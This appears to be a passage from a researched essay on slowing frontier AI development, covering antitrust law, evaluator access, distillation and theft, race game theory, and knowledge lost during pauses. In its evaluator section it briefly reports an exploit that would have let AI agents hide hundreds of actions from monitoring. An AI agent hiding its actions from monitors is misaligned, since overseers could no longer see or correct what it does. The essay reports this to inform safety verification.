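Altman agreed that developers needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI replied that "Dario is right", but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version would do little to slow a race to AGI, since a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta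 Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

None of them committed to a slower pace, but Altman and Amodei promised to let outsiders watch, which could make a later agreement easier to check.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It also covers internal controls and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Meta's head had doubted the need for a slowdown and may have signed because the accord didn't require one.

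In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to pass a law making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. He still opposes a full pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait for itself, with an exception for safety work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

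The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait for each new model hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei says he wants. The true delay would be shorter in both cases, because the previous model can continue the research while the new one waits.

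Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They said that OpenAI's September pause had hurt its competitive position, and that without shared standards a developer that slows down can't tell whether others are doing the same. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raise them as safety methods improve. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that they gave governments no specific role and didn't explain who would check the limits or what would happen to a developer that ignored them. The two leading developers therefore disagree about whether the law or an agreement among companies should set the pace.

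### Is an agreement to slow down legal?

American law lets a company slow down by itself. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement on pacing could be one. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, including those in which competitors simply agree to produce less. They judge others by the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. A promise to slow down together could be condemned automatically, in which case a good safety argument probably wouldn't save it. A court would view joint safety research much more favorably if each company still set its own timetable.

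In a 1978 case that Holland & Knight cite, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court refused to accept the defence that competition itself was harmful. The argument for pacing AI development is uncomfortably close to that defence.

European law could also be a problem for an agreement between AI developers to slow down. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, compares such an agreement to a case against carmakers. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million, even though they hadn't fixed prices, because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could answer that they would be delaying a dangerous technology, while the carmakers held back one that reduces pollution,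 but they would still be agreeing to hold back technology.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay. They argue that a joint slowdown would give customers fewer improvements for the same price. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* explains their argument with another example about cars. Four carmakers may each decide to add a safety feature before building their next model, but they are not allowed to agree that none will build a faster car. The plaintiffs trace the alleged agreement to the employees' statement in July.

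To win an antitrust case over a slowdown, plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies agreed to it, and applauding a rival's essay may not count as an agreement. Courts generally allow companies to copy each other if each decides for itself, so the law leaves room for firms to watch their rivals and match their pace. But rivals who are already racing may need to talk before they can slow down, and that conversation is legally risky.

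Amodei proposes that the government mediate or waive the competition rules. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request to let competing developers discuss joint limits on pace. Existing law offers less. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, and the Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but customers could still sue. Congress could avoid the problem by imposing the slowdown itself, since companies that obey a law don't need an agreement with each other. Companies are also allowed to lobby for such a law together.

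Trump seems unlikely to help. He responded to the September proposals by calling the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX". Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to start giving people confidence in its safety. He is right about evaluators, because each company can admit them without consulting its rivals, but companies would have to consult each other to set a common speed limit.

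### Does pacing protect the leaders?

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. The French developer Mistral accused some leading companies of seeking rules that would favour them over competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and then shut others out.

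Amodei's first essay gives these critics some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every developer slows down equally, the leaders stay ahead and keep their customers, just as a freeze between two countries preserves the stronger one's lead. When he wrote the essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was winning the race.

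However, a company that slows down alone gives competitors a chance to catch up. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", which is hard to reconcile with a plan to shut competitors out. The leaders' advantage would also shrink under a joint agreement that set a limit near their present level. Amodei's waiting period would apply mainly to companies at the frontier, so a smaller company could develop weaker models without waiting. Audits and risk reports could still be a heavier burden for a small developer that wanted to compete at the frontier.

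A leading company's warning can be true even if it serves the company's interests. Karpf accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei partly agrees, writing in his second essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Le Pogam doesn't trust the regulators either, because Amodei's plan would give officials great power over AI, and Amodei doesn't explain how to keep them honest.

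### Would anyone know if a company had stopped?

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its training run, and perhaps nobody outside will see the run begin. Tech Trenches raises this objection but still believes that the company postponed something, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Outsiders can't tell from the prospectus what the company used its chips for instead. A company might also postpone a run for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of computing power.

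A company's product releases are a poor guide to whether it has paused. Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, during the delay. Developers train models months before they sell them, so a six-week pause could begin and end before competitors noticed any difference. A competitor willing to match a real pause can't safely respond to one it learns about so late.

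Evaluators inside the company could shorten this lag. In October, Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), and METR will publish its risk assessments. In November, METR reported that AI assistance was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Competitors would need measurements like this to tell whether a company had slowed down.

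OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but said the terms fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. He later wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company was providing the full access it had pledged, partly because each has intellectual property to protect, a problem governments also face with inspections.

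Evaluators also need to be independent. Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, for the evaluation, and the two companies run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer they do significant business with. Two of three employees OpenAI dismissed in the autumn said they believed it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

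Even good access doesn't guarantee a clear answer. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found an exploit at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the repairs. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or disprove in public. For example, a company that had paused could claim that it hadn't started any training run above a certain size since a certain date.

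Checking that companies have slowed down, rather than stopped, also requires a common measure of progress. OpenAI has proposed *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures with private code, so a competitor would have to trust them unless an evaluator could run the same test on both companies' models.

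## What changes if key knowledge leaks to a rival?

A developer that gives evaluators access still wants to keep its methods from competitors. If those methods leak, it has less reason to race, because its rival gets some of the benefit of its work. In the invented table, a developer racing alone wins 90% of the time when there is no disaster. That figure is plausible only if the slower rival can't copy what the racer learns.

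### What a rival can copy

A rival that steals a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, gets the model without paying to train it and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. But running a model also takes compute. If the United States and China ran the same model on the same fraction of their computing power, the United States could run about seven copies for each Chinese one. If those copies were doing AI research, the United States would probably soon have a better model, and China would have to steal that one too.

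*Algorithmic methods* are the techniques a developer uses to train and run its models. They spread through published papers, employees who change jobs, and spying. A rival that learns better methods gets more from every chip it has, and can use those methods for all its later models. Suppose the leader has seven times as many chips as its rival, and its methods get three times as much out of each one. Its combined advantage is 21 to 1. If the methods leak, that falls only to 7 to 1, because the leader still has more chips.

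In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains that this doesn't require the stronger model's code or weights. A Reuters review of over 300 Chinese documents, published in Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. It can put selected skills into smaller models that cost less to run. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that developers short of compute like distillation because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query many times.

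Distillation also helps more with *post-training*, which refines how a model does particular tasks, than with *pretraining*, which gives the model its basic abilities and takes a great deal of compute. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mostly affects post-training, and so the smaller releases between flagship models (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Limits on compute affect the large pretraining runs that flagship models need. A rival that distils therefore still has to pretrain its own model or find one that somebody else has pretrained.

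### Fast followers and known thefts

OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons step by step, in September 2024 and kept its training method secret. Within two months, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had copied some of o1's behaviour by training a version of Alibaba's Qwen on 10,750 examples derived from o1's answers. In January 2025, four months after o1's release, DeepSeek released a rival reasoning model, R1, and published a description of its training. Other advances may spread more slowly, especially if a developer uses them only internally.

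There is less public evidence about theft, and little about thefts of model weights from leading developers, partly because thieves and victims both have reasons to keep quiet. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that connects them while he was involved with Chinese technology companies. Such knowledge helps a country build data centres, but it doesn't provide a finished model. Weights can also leak without a break-in. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers.

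### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks to operators linked to Alibaba. In September, it reported nearly 200 million exchanges connected with suspected distillation.

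SCSP, an American think tank that wants the United States to protect its lead, reports in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody has independently verified the February and June figures. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much a developer gained. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, and the Shanghai researchers used just 5,000 answers.

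On 8 September, three American security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) went further and accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of their strategy, probably with their government's knowledge. The agencies' report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), describes a grey market of "transfer stations", which pass on requests to American models and hide where the requests come from.

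The advisory lists 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list can't be right as it stands, because it includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The mistake may only be in the dates, and it doesn't refute the other accusations.

China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms.

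The complaint about double standards has some support. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. Critics also point out that American developers trained their models on other people's books and articles without permission. But Anthropic alleges the use of false accounts to get round a ban, which is different from using a model openly.

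Chinese officials were more flexible in private. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation but said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. The Chinese side made no firm commitments.

### How much did copying help?

The same official said Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture.

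SCSP warns that benchmark scores can't separate what Chinese engineers discovered from what they copied. On an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November. A later comparison put Kimi K3 five points behind Claude Fable 5. The lead grew during 2025 while, according to the security agencies, more Chinese companies were taking up distillation, so copying evidently wasn't enough to keep pace that year.

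American developers' efforts to make copying harder provide better evidence. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* said that safeguards had slowed Moonshot and partly caused Z.AI to miss its November date for a new flagship model, GLM-5.5. That suggests distillation was useful to both. Even so, Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month, and claimed that a new design let it match models about three to four times its size. Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. One developer alone can't stop the copying if its competitors offer similar models, and Chinese firms can also buy records of other people's conversations with American models.

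Compute seems to limit Moonshot more than knowledge does. It rents much of its computing power abroad, and the American rule of November 2026 covers rentals above roughly 750 H100s. A source told Reuters that Moonshot would expect the time between major releases to rise from six months to a year or more if it lost this access completely. If so, a lack of compute can still hold a rival back after leaks have narrowed the gap in knowledge.

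### A smaller reward for racing

In the original table, a lone racer's payoff was 52. Suppose leaks help a slow rival keep up, so that the lone racer wins less often. The next table keeps the loss from a disaster at 100 and the chance of a disaster at 20% when only one side races. Each side still gets 42.5 if both go slowly and 5 if both race.

| Lone racer's chance of winning if there is no disaster | Payoff for racing alone | Payoff for going slowly alone | Kind of game |
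|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 52 | −12 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 75% | 40 | 0 | stag hunt |
| 60% | 28 | 12 | going slowly is dominant |

If a lone racer has a 75% chance of winning when there is no disaster, and there is an 80% chance of no disaster, it wins 60% of the time, which is worth 60. The risk of disaster subtracts 20, leaving a payoff of 40, less than the 42.5 it would get if both rivals went slowly. But against a rival that races, going slowly earns nothing and racing earns 5, so each still wants to race if it expects the other to. If the lone racer's chance of winning without a disaster is 60%, each rival does better by going slowly, whether the other races or goes slowly.

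The dilemma becomes a stag hunt once a lone racer's chance of winning falls below about 78%, and going slowly becomes the dominant strategy below about 69%. Between those figures, small changes in the chance of winning greatly affect how much trust the rivals need. At 75%, a rival should go slowly if it sees at least a 67% chance that the other will, but at 70% it needs to see only a 13% chance.

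Stolen weights or methods could plausibly have this effect, because they might let the slower side reach AGI first. Distillation fits the table less well, because a developer that learns from a rival's finished model usually stays behind it. Scott Bessent says that Chinese companies "can never get ahead" that way. Distillation may instead make second place more valuable, which can also remove the dilemma.

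### When leaks make a race more dangerous

Leaks discourage racing only if the racer expects them. Suppose a developer thinks its security is excellent and puts its chance of winning alone at 90%, but its rival has broken in and the real chance is 60%. The developer races, expecting a payoff of at least 52 if the rival goes slowly. The rival does go slowly, because copying the developer's work gives it a payoff of 12, while racing would give it 5. The developer then gets only 28, and the world still faces a 20% chance of disaster.

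A leak can also take away time that a cautious leader would have spent on safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows all capabilities and enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives the leader's AI an 80% chance of being safe. If a theft halves the lead, the chance falls to 40%, because the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead.

Governments might react in a similar way. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a frontrunner with an 80% chance of winning would pause even while the other state raced, if it rated the harm from losing control at 100. If leaks erased its lead, it would pause only if it trusted the other state to pause too. Leaks would therefore make the leader unwilling to pause alone, but make the trailing state more willing to join a mutual pause.

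Leaked knowledge can also reach more than one rival. In the earlier example, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a dangerous model from 100 units to about 33. If those algorithms leaked, a developer with 40 units could join the race. Many leading Chinese models have freely available weights, so skills their developers copied from a closed American model can pass to anyone with enough hardware to run the Chinese models.

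Extra racers make trust harder to maintain. In the 75% case, a rival needs a 67% chance that nobody else will race. If there is one other developer and it is 80% likely to hold back, that is enough. If there are two such developers, and they decide independently, the chance that both hold back is 64%, which is too low. (This assumes that a single racer does as much harm to the group as it would to one rival.)

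Finally, whoever copies a model may run it with fewer safeguards, which makes a disaster more likely. Suppose this adds ten percentage points to the risk in the 75% case whenever anyone races. Racing alone is then worth 22.5 instead of 40, so a rival that understands the danger needs only an 11% chance that the other will go slowly to do the same. But if both race, each expects to lose 10 instead of gaining 5. A rival that doesn't understand the danger will race as before and face the higher risk.

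### Theft in 43 simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what players do when theft is an option in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to "radically transformative AI". The term means AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and it includes AGI.

Players form four teams, usually two governments (the United States and China) and two technology companies. In each turn, which covers two years, every team chooses up to two policy actions and the AI research it will pursue, and it can keep these choices secret. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done, and a facilitator works out the results, sometimes with dice. A team that completes the most advanced AI must also roll to find out whether that AI is safe.

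The study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. Three facilitators separately listed what they remembered, then grouped their answers in a session that a fourth author led. They had written records for 17 games.

Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events across all the games. Surprisingly often, one side led in AI research late in the game while the other led in hacking, so a theft in the final turn could wipe out a lead that had taken the whole game to build. These thefts often surprised players who had neglected security. The two sides sometimes negotiated afterward and sometimes attacked each other. Several teams often finished their most advanced AI in the same turn, and if any of those systems was unsafe, the game ended badly for everyone.

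The frequent thefts evidently didn't persuade players that racing was pointless. Companies also almost always raced when all research was public. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly. The facilitator then asked each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one well-resourced team cheated. No team delayed the release of its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Some players paused development earlier, and their games often went better.

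These results show how a race might unfold, but they are weak evidence about how often real thefts would succeed. The rules gave every team hacking abilities and allowed secret attacks, and building up those abilities was one way to win. The facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of many actions and wrote the study. Most players came from Europe and North America, and many already worked on AI or were training to, so it is unclear whether Chinese officials would behave like the people who played them.

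### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Better security lets a leader slow down without losing its lead to theft, which can make a cautious leader more willing to pause. But if it raises a lone racer's chance of winning from 75% back to 90%, it also turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that secures its work before there is an agreement may therefore make one harder to reach.

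Secrecy also delays the discovery of cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with a disaster hazard of 7% a year, pacing can last only if rivals notice a breach within about two years. A security programme meant only to stop thieves would still make pacing unsustainable if it lengthened detection time from one year to three. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw a related effect in their games, where open military build-ups could be less destabilising than hacking abilities that teams developed in private.

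Secrecy about methods damages trust more than secrecy about weights. Developers can protect the weights with guards, isolated computers and encryption while inspectors still count the chips and measure how long they run. But a government that knows its rival has 50,000 chips, and not how efficiently it uses them, can't tell how quickly the rival could reach a forbidden capability. It might then assume the worst and race. Publishing the methods, as the AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes, would remove much of that doubt, but it would also help everyone else who has chips.

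Barnett and Scher point out that rivals relying on threats of sabotage would need security strong enough to keep terrorists and other private groups from stealing a model, yet weak enough for governments to watch and sabotage each other's projects. A developer can't easily choose that level of security, because it doesn't know how good its rivals' spies are.

Measures against distillation can reduce trust too. The American security agencies recommend that developers subtly alter a model's answers when they suspect someone of copying it. If a developer mistook an outside evaluator for someone copying the model, the evaluator would be testing a worse version of it. Evaluators would therefore need access that the developer had agreed not to tamper with.

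The surest way to prevent distillation is to keep a model private. If Chinese developers depend on American models as heavily as Washington believes, an American company that stopped developing new models would slow Chinese developers too, because they would have nothing better to copy. The researchers in Shanghai also warned of this dependence. But a company could stop releasing models and keep training them. Either way, its rivals would have no newer model to copy, and they couldn't tell from outside whether the company had slowed down or was racing in private.

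## What changes if key knowledge is forgotten during a pause?

Firms can lose knowledge during a pause as well as leak it. In the pacing model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a pause leaves a firm's capability unchanged and that the firm can resume at any time. That assumption is reasonable for OpenAI's 11-day stop in September 2026. During a ten-year pause, though, engineers would retire or move to other work, suppliers would close production lines, and younger staff would never have practised what the agreement banned. Restarting would take longer, and perhaps much longer for one side than for the other.

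### Could the world forget how to build a nuclear weapon?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the common claim that nobody can uninvent the atomic bomb is only partly true. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that people hold through practice and documents do not fully record. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't write instructions that would teach someone else to do it.

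Explicit knowledge lasts as long as somebody keeps the documents, but tacit knowledge is lost when the people who have it die without training successors. Later generations might recreate it, but they would have no complete instructions, so relearning could be as hard as the original invention. In *Knowing Machines*, which contains a later version of the article, MacKenzie suggests that a gap of about two generations in designing and making nuclear weapons might be long enough for the tacit knowledge to be lost.

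The history of the first atomic bomb supports this. Physicists knew most of the relevant physics by early 1943, and some expected the rest to be easy. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

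Copying the atomic bomb was also hard. In 1945, the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb, and Soviet scientists set out to reproduce it. They needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people at first but needed many times that number.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then, American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said the programs still left out important physics. One designer considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of an explosion's measured energy. Another had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and couldn't. A new designer needed about five years to become useful. In the late 1980s, the United States had only about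 50 to 70 fully experienced designers, depending on who was counting.

### Objections to the argument

The designers had a reason to stress how much their judgement mattered. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, governments were under pressure to end nuclear tests, and the Livermore laboratory argued that nobody could be sure of ageing weapons without testing them. MacKenzie acknowledges this, but adds that laboratory staff who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge was important. Ray Kidder, the one Livermore designer who publicly disagreed with the laboratory, thought that experienced designers could vouch for the weapons without tests, which would make their skills more important.

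The Soviet example is also hard to interpret, because the Soviet Union had to build an industry to produce plutonium as well as design a bomb. Livermore is a better comparison because it opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents and American nuclear material. Even so, its first three tests were failures or disappointments, and its first success came in March 1955. But Livermore had deliberately tried different designs in those first tests, so the failures don't show that it couldn't have copied an old one.

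In the 1960s, Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design. This seems to contradict MacKenzie and Spinardi, but the physicists never had to build anything, and they had expert help that a team starting again after two generations would not have. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing and anonymous bomb designers worked out the result, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*.

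A harder objection to answer is that everyone now knows an atomic bomb is possible and roughly which approaches worked. Civilian nuclear power would also preserve many of the skills, and a government in a hurry could settle for a crude weapon. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people prepared to take short cuts might build one reasonably quickly.

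Forgetting might delay a new bomb by years without making it impossible, but an agreement may need only enough delay for other governments to respond. Governments also wouldn't have to rely on forgetting alone. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons programme, which also involves its materials and institutions.

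### Losing and recovering Fogbank

The United States once forgot how to make Fogbank, a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. It made Fogbank in the 1980s and later dismantled every production facility except a small pilot plant. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that when the government began a programme to refurbish the W76 in 2000, the agency in charge had few records of how to make the material, and almost all the experts had retired or left.

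The agency knew this was a serious risk. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process. In the meantime, it planned to practise at the pilot plant. But the new plant opened about a year late, and the agency interrupted the practice when it moved the money to other weapons. It had also considered an easier substitute but rejected it because it was confident it could make Fogbank again.

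In March 2007, the agency found problems in its final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead, due that September, was a year late. GAO put the cost at $69 million. Of that, $22 million went to solving the production problems, $23 million to developing a substitute, and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant on stand-by, partly so that its technicians wouldn't lose their skills.

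Los Alamos's own account, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained" (2009), traced the trouble to an impurity that was present in the original ingredients but removed by modern cleaning. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s hadn't realised that the impurity mattered. Nobody held this knowledge, even tacitly, so better records or interviews with retired staff might not have helped.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that GAO's findings point to poor planning at least as much as to the loss of trained staff. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* also concludes that the government only had to give Fogbank more attention. GAO's dates support both, since the plant opened a year late and the warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long. A government in an urgent race would probably manage the work better. But the agency's confidence is also a warning, because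 a country that agrees to a pause could be badly wrong about how quickly it could restart.

### How fast do organisations forget?

Economists have measured forgetting in factories by treating experience as a stock that grows with each unit produced and shrinks a little each month. They then estimate the rate of loss that best explains how much labour each unit took.

*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) estimated that American shipyards building Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War lost about 25% of their experience each month. At that rate, only about 3% would be left after a year without production. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used better data on the same yards and found a loss of only about 4% to 6% a month. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) estimated that Lockheed lost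 about 39% of its experience a year while building the L-1011 TriStar airliner.

On a typical learning curve, a factory's labour per unit falls by 20% each time its experience doubles, so it rises by 25% each time its experience halves. The next table applies that curve to each estimate. The last column shows the time needed to restart, assuming that it would be six months if nobody had forgotten anything and that it rises in line with labour per unit.

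| Estimate | Experience left after a year's pause | Labour needed per unit | Time to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, ships | 3% | 3 times as much | 18 months |
| Thompson, ships | 48–61% | 17–27% more | 7–8 months |
| Benkard, aircraft | 61% | 17% more | 7 months |

Applying these figures to AI means extrapolating from very different industries. Shipyards and aircraft factories employ thousands of people on repeated tasks, while a few hundred specialists might train a leading AI model. The factories also slowed down or changed their output, but a pause could stop some AI work completely. Even for the same ships, estimates of forgetting range from slight to almost total, so nobody could confidently predict how long AI developers would take to restart.

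### What forgetting does to a lead

Most models of research races leave out forgetting. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) includes it. In its model, two firms compete to make a discovery, and each firm's chance of success at any moment depends on its current effort and its accumulated knowledge, which grows with effort and decays at a constant rate.

Suppose that knowledge decays at 5% a month, and that the leader has the equivalent of 16 months' work while its rival has 8. If both stop, each loses half of its knowledge in about 14 months. The leader then has 8 months' work and the rival has 4, so the lead has shrunk from eight months to four. In the pacing model, the lead would have stayed the same. Forgetting therefore makes a freeze less attractive to the leader, which loses more knowledge than its rival. It may make a freeze more attractive to the side that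 is behind.

In Doraszelski's model, a firm tends to put in less effort as its knowledge grows, because that knowledge already improves its chances of winning. A firm that is behind may also work harder than the leader to catch up. Both results suggest that a race could be more intense after a long pause, since both sides would have less knowledge. The model doesn't include disasters, so it can't be used to estimate how much more dangerous that race would be.

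### Restarting after a breach

Schelling (1962) considered a similar race in *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament*. Even if countries destroyed all their weapons, they would still know how to make new ones, and a crisis could start a race to rearm. He argued that disarmament would last only if rearming first brought little advantage, so that a country that suspected a rival of rearming could respond without rushing.

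An invented example shows how forgetting affects that advantage. Two rivals have paused, and one secretly restarts. The other notices after four months and restarts too.

| Who has forgotten | Months the cheat needs | Months the honest side needs | Who finishes first | Time to respond before the cheat finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 6 | 6 | cheat, by 4 months | 2 months |
| both | 12 | 12 | cheat, by 4 months | 8 months |
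| only the honest side | 6 | 12 | cheat, by 10 months | 2 months |
| only the cheat | 12 | 6 | honest side, by 2 months | 8 months |

If both sides forget key knowledge during a pause, each takes six months longer to build AGI, so a side that cheats still leads by four months. But its breakout time grows from two months to eight, which gives inspectors longer to detect the cheating and other governments longer to impose sanctions or sabotage the project. If nobody uses the extra time, cheating is almost as tempting as before.

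A longer race also makes luck more likely to cancel out a head start. Suppose the cheat starts 4 months early, and each side's restart is independently equally likely to take a quarter less time than expected or a quarter more. If both expect to need 6 months, the honest side can't catch up, because it finishes 8.5 months after the cheat starts at best, and the cheat finishes after 7.5 at worst. If both expect to need 12, the honest side has a one-in-four chance of winning, because it finishes after 13 months if it needs only 9, and the cheat may need 15.

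Uneven forgetting is much worse for the honest side. The cheat's lead rises to ten months, but nobody gets extra time to stop it. A country might end up in this position because it lets its experts leave while its rival moves its own experts into other government jobs. Neither side would be breaking an agreement that covers only chips and training runs.

### What AI developers could forget

Chip-making probably depends most on tacit knowledge. Although TSMC already had the documents and machines for its first advanced factory in Arizona, it postponed production from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of skilled workers, and flew in experienced technicians from Taiwan. Intel has a policy called "Copy Exactly!", under which a new factory reproduces even seemingly unimportant details of an old one, because the company can't be sure which details affect the chips.

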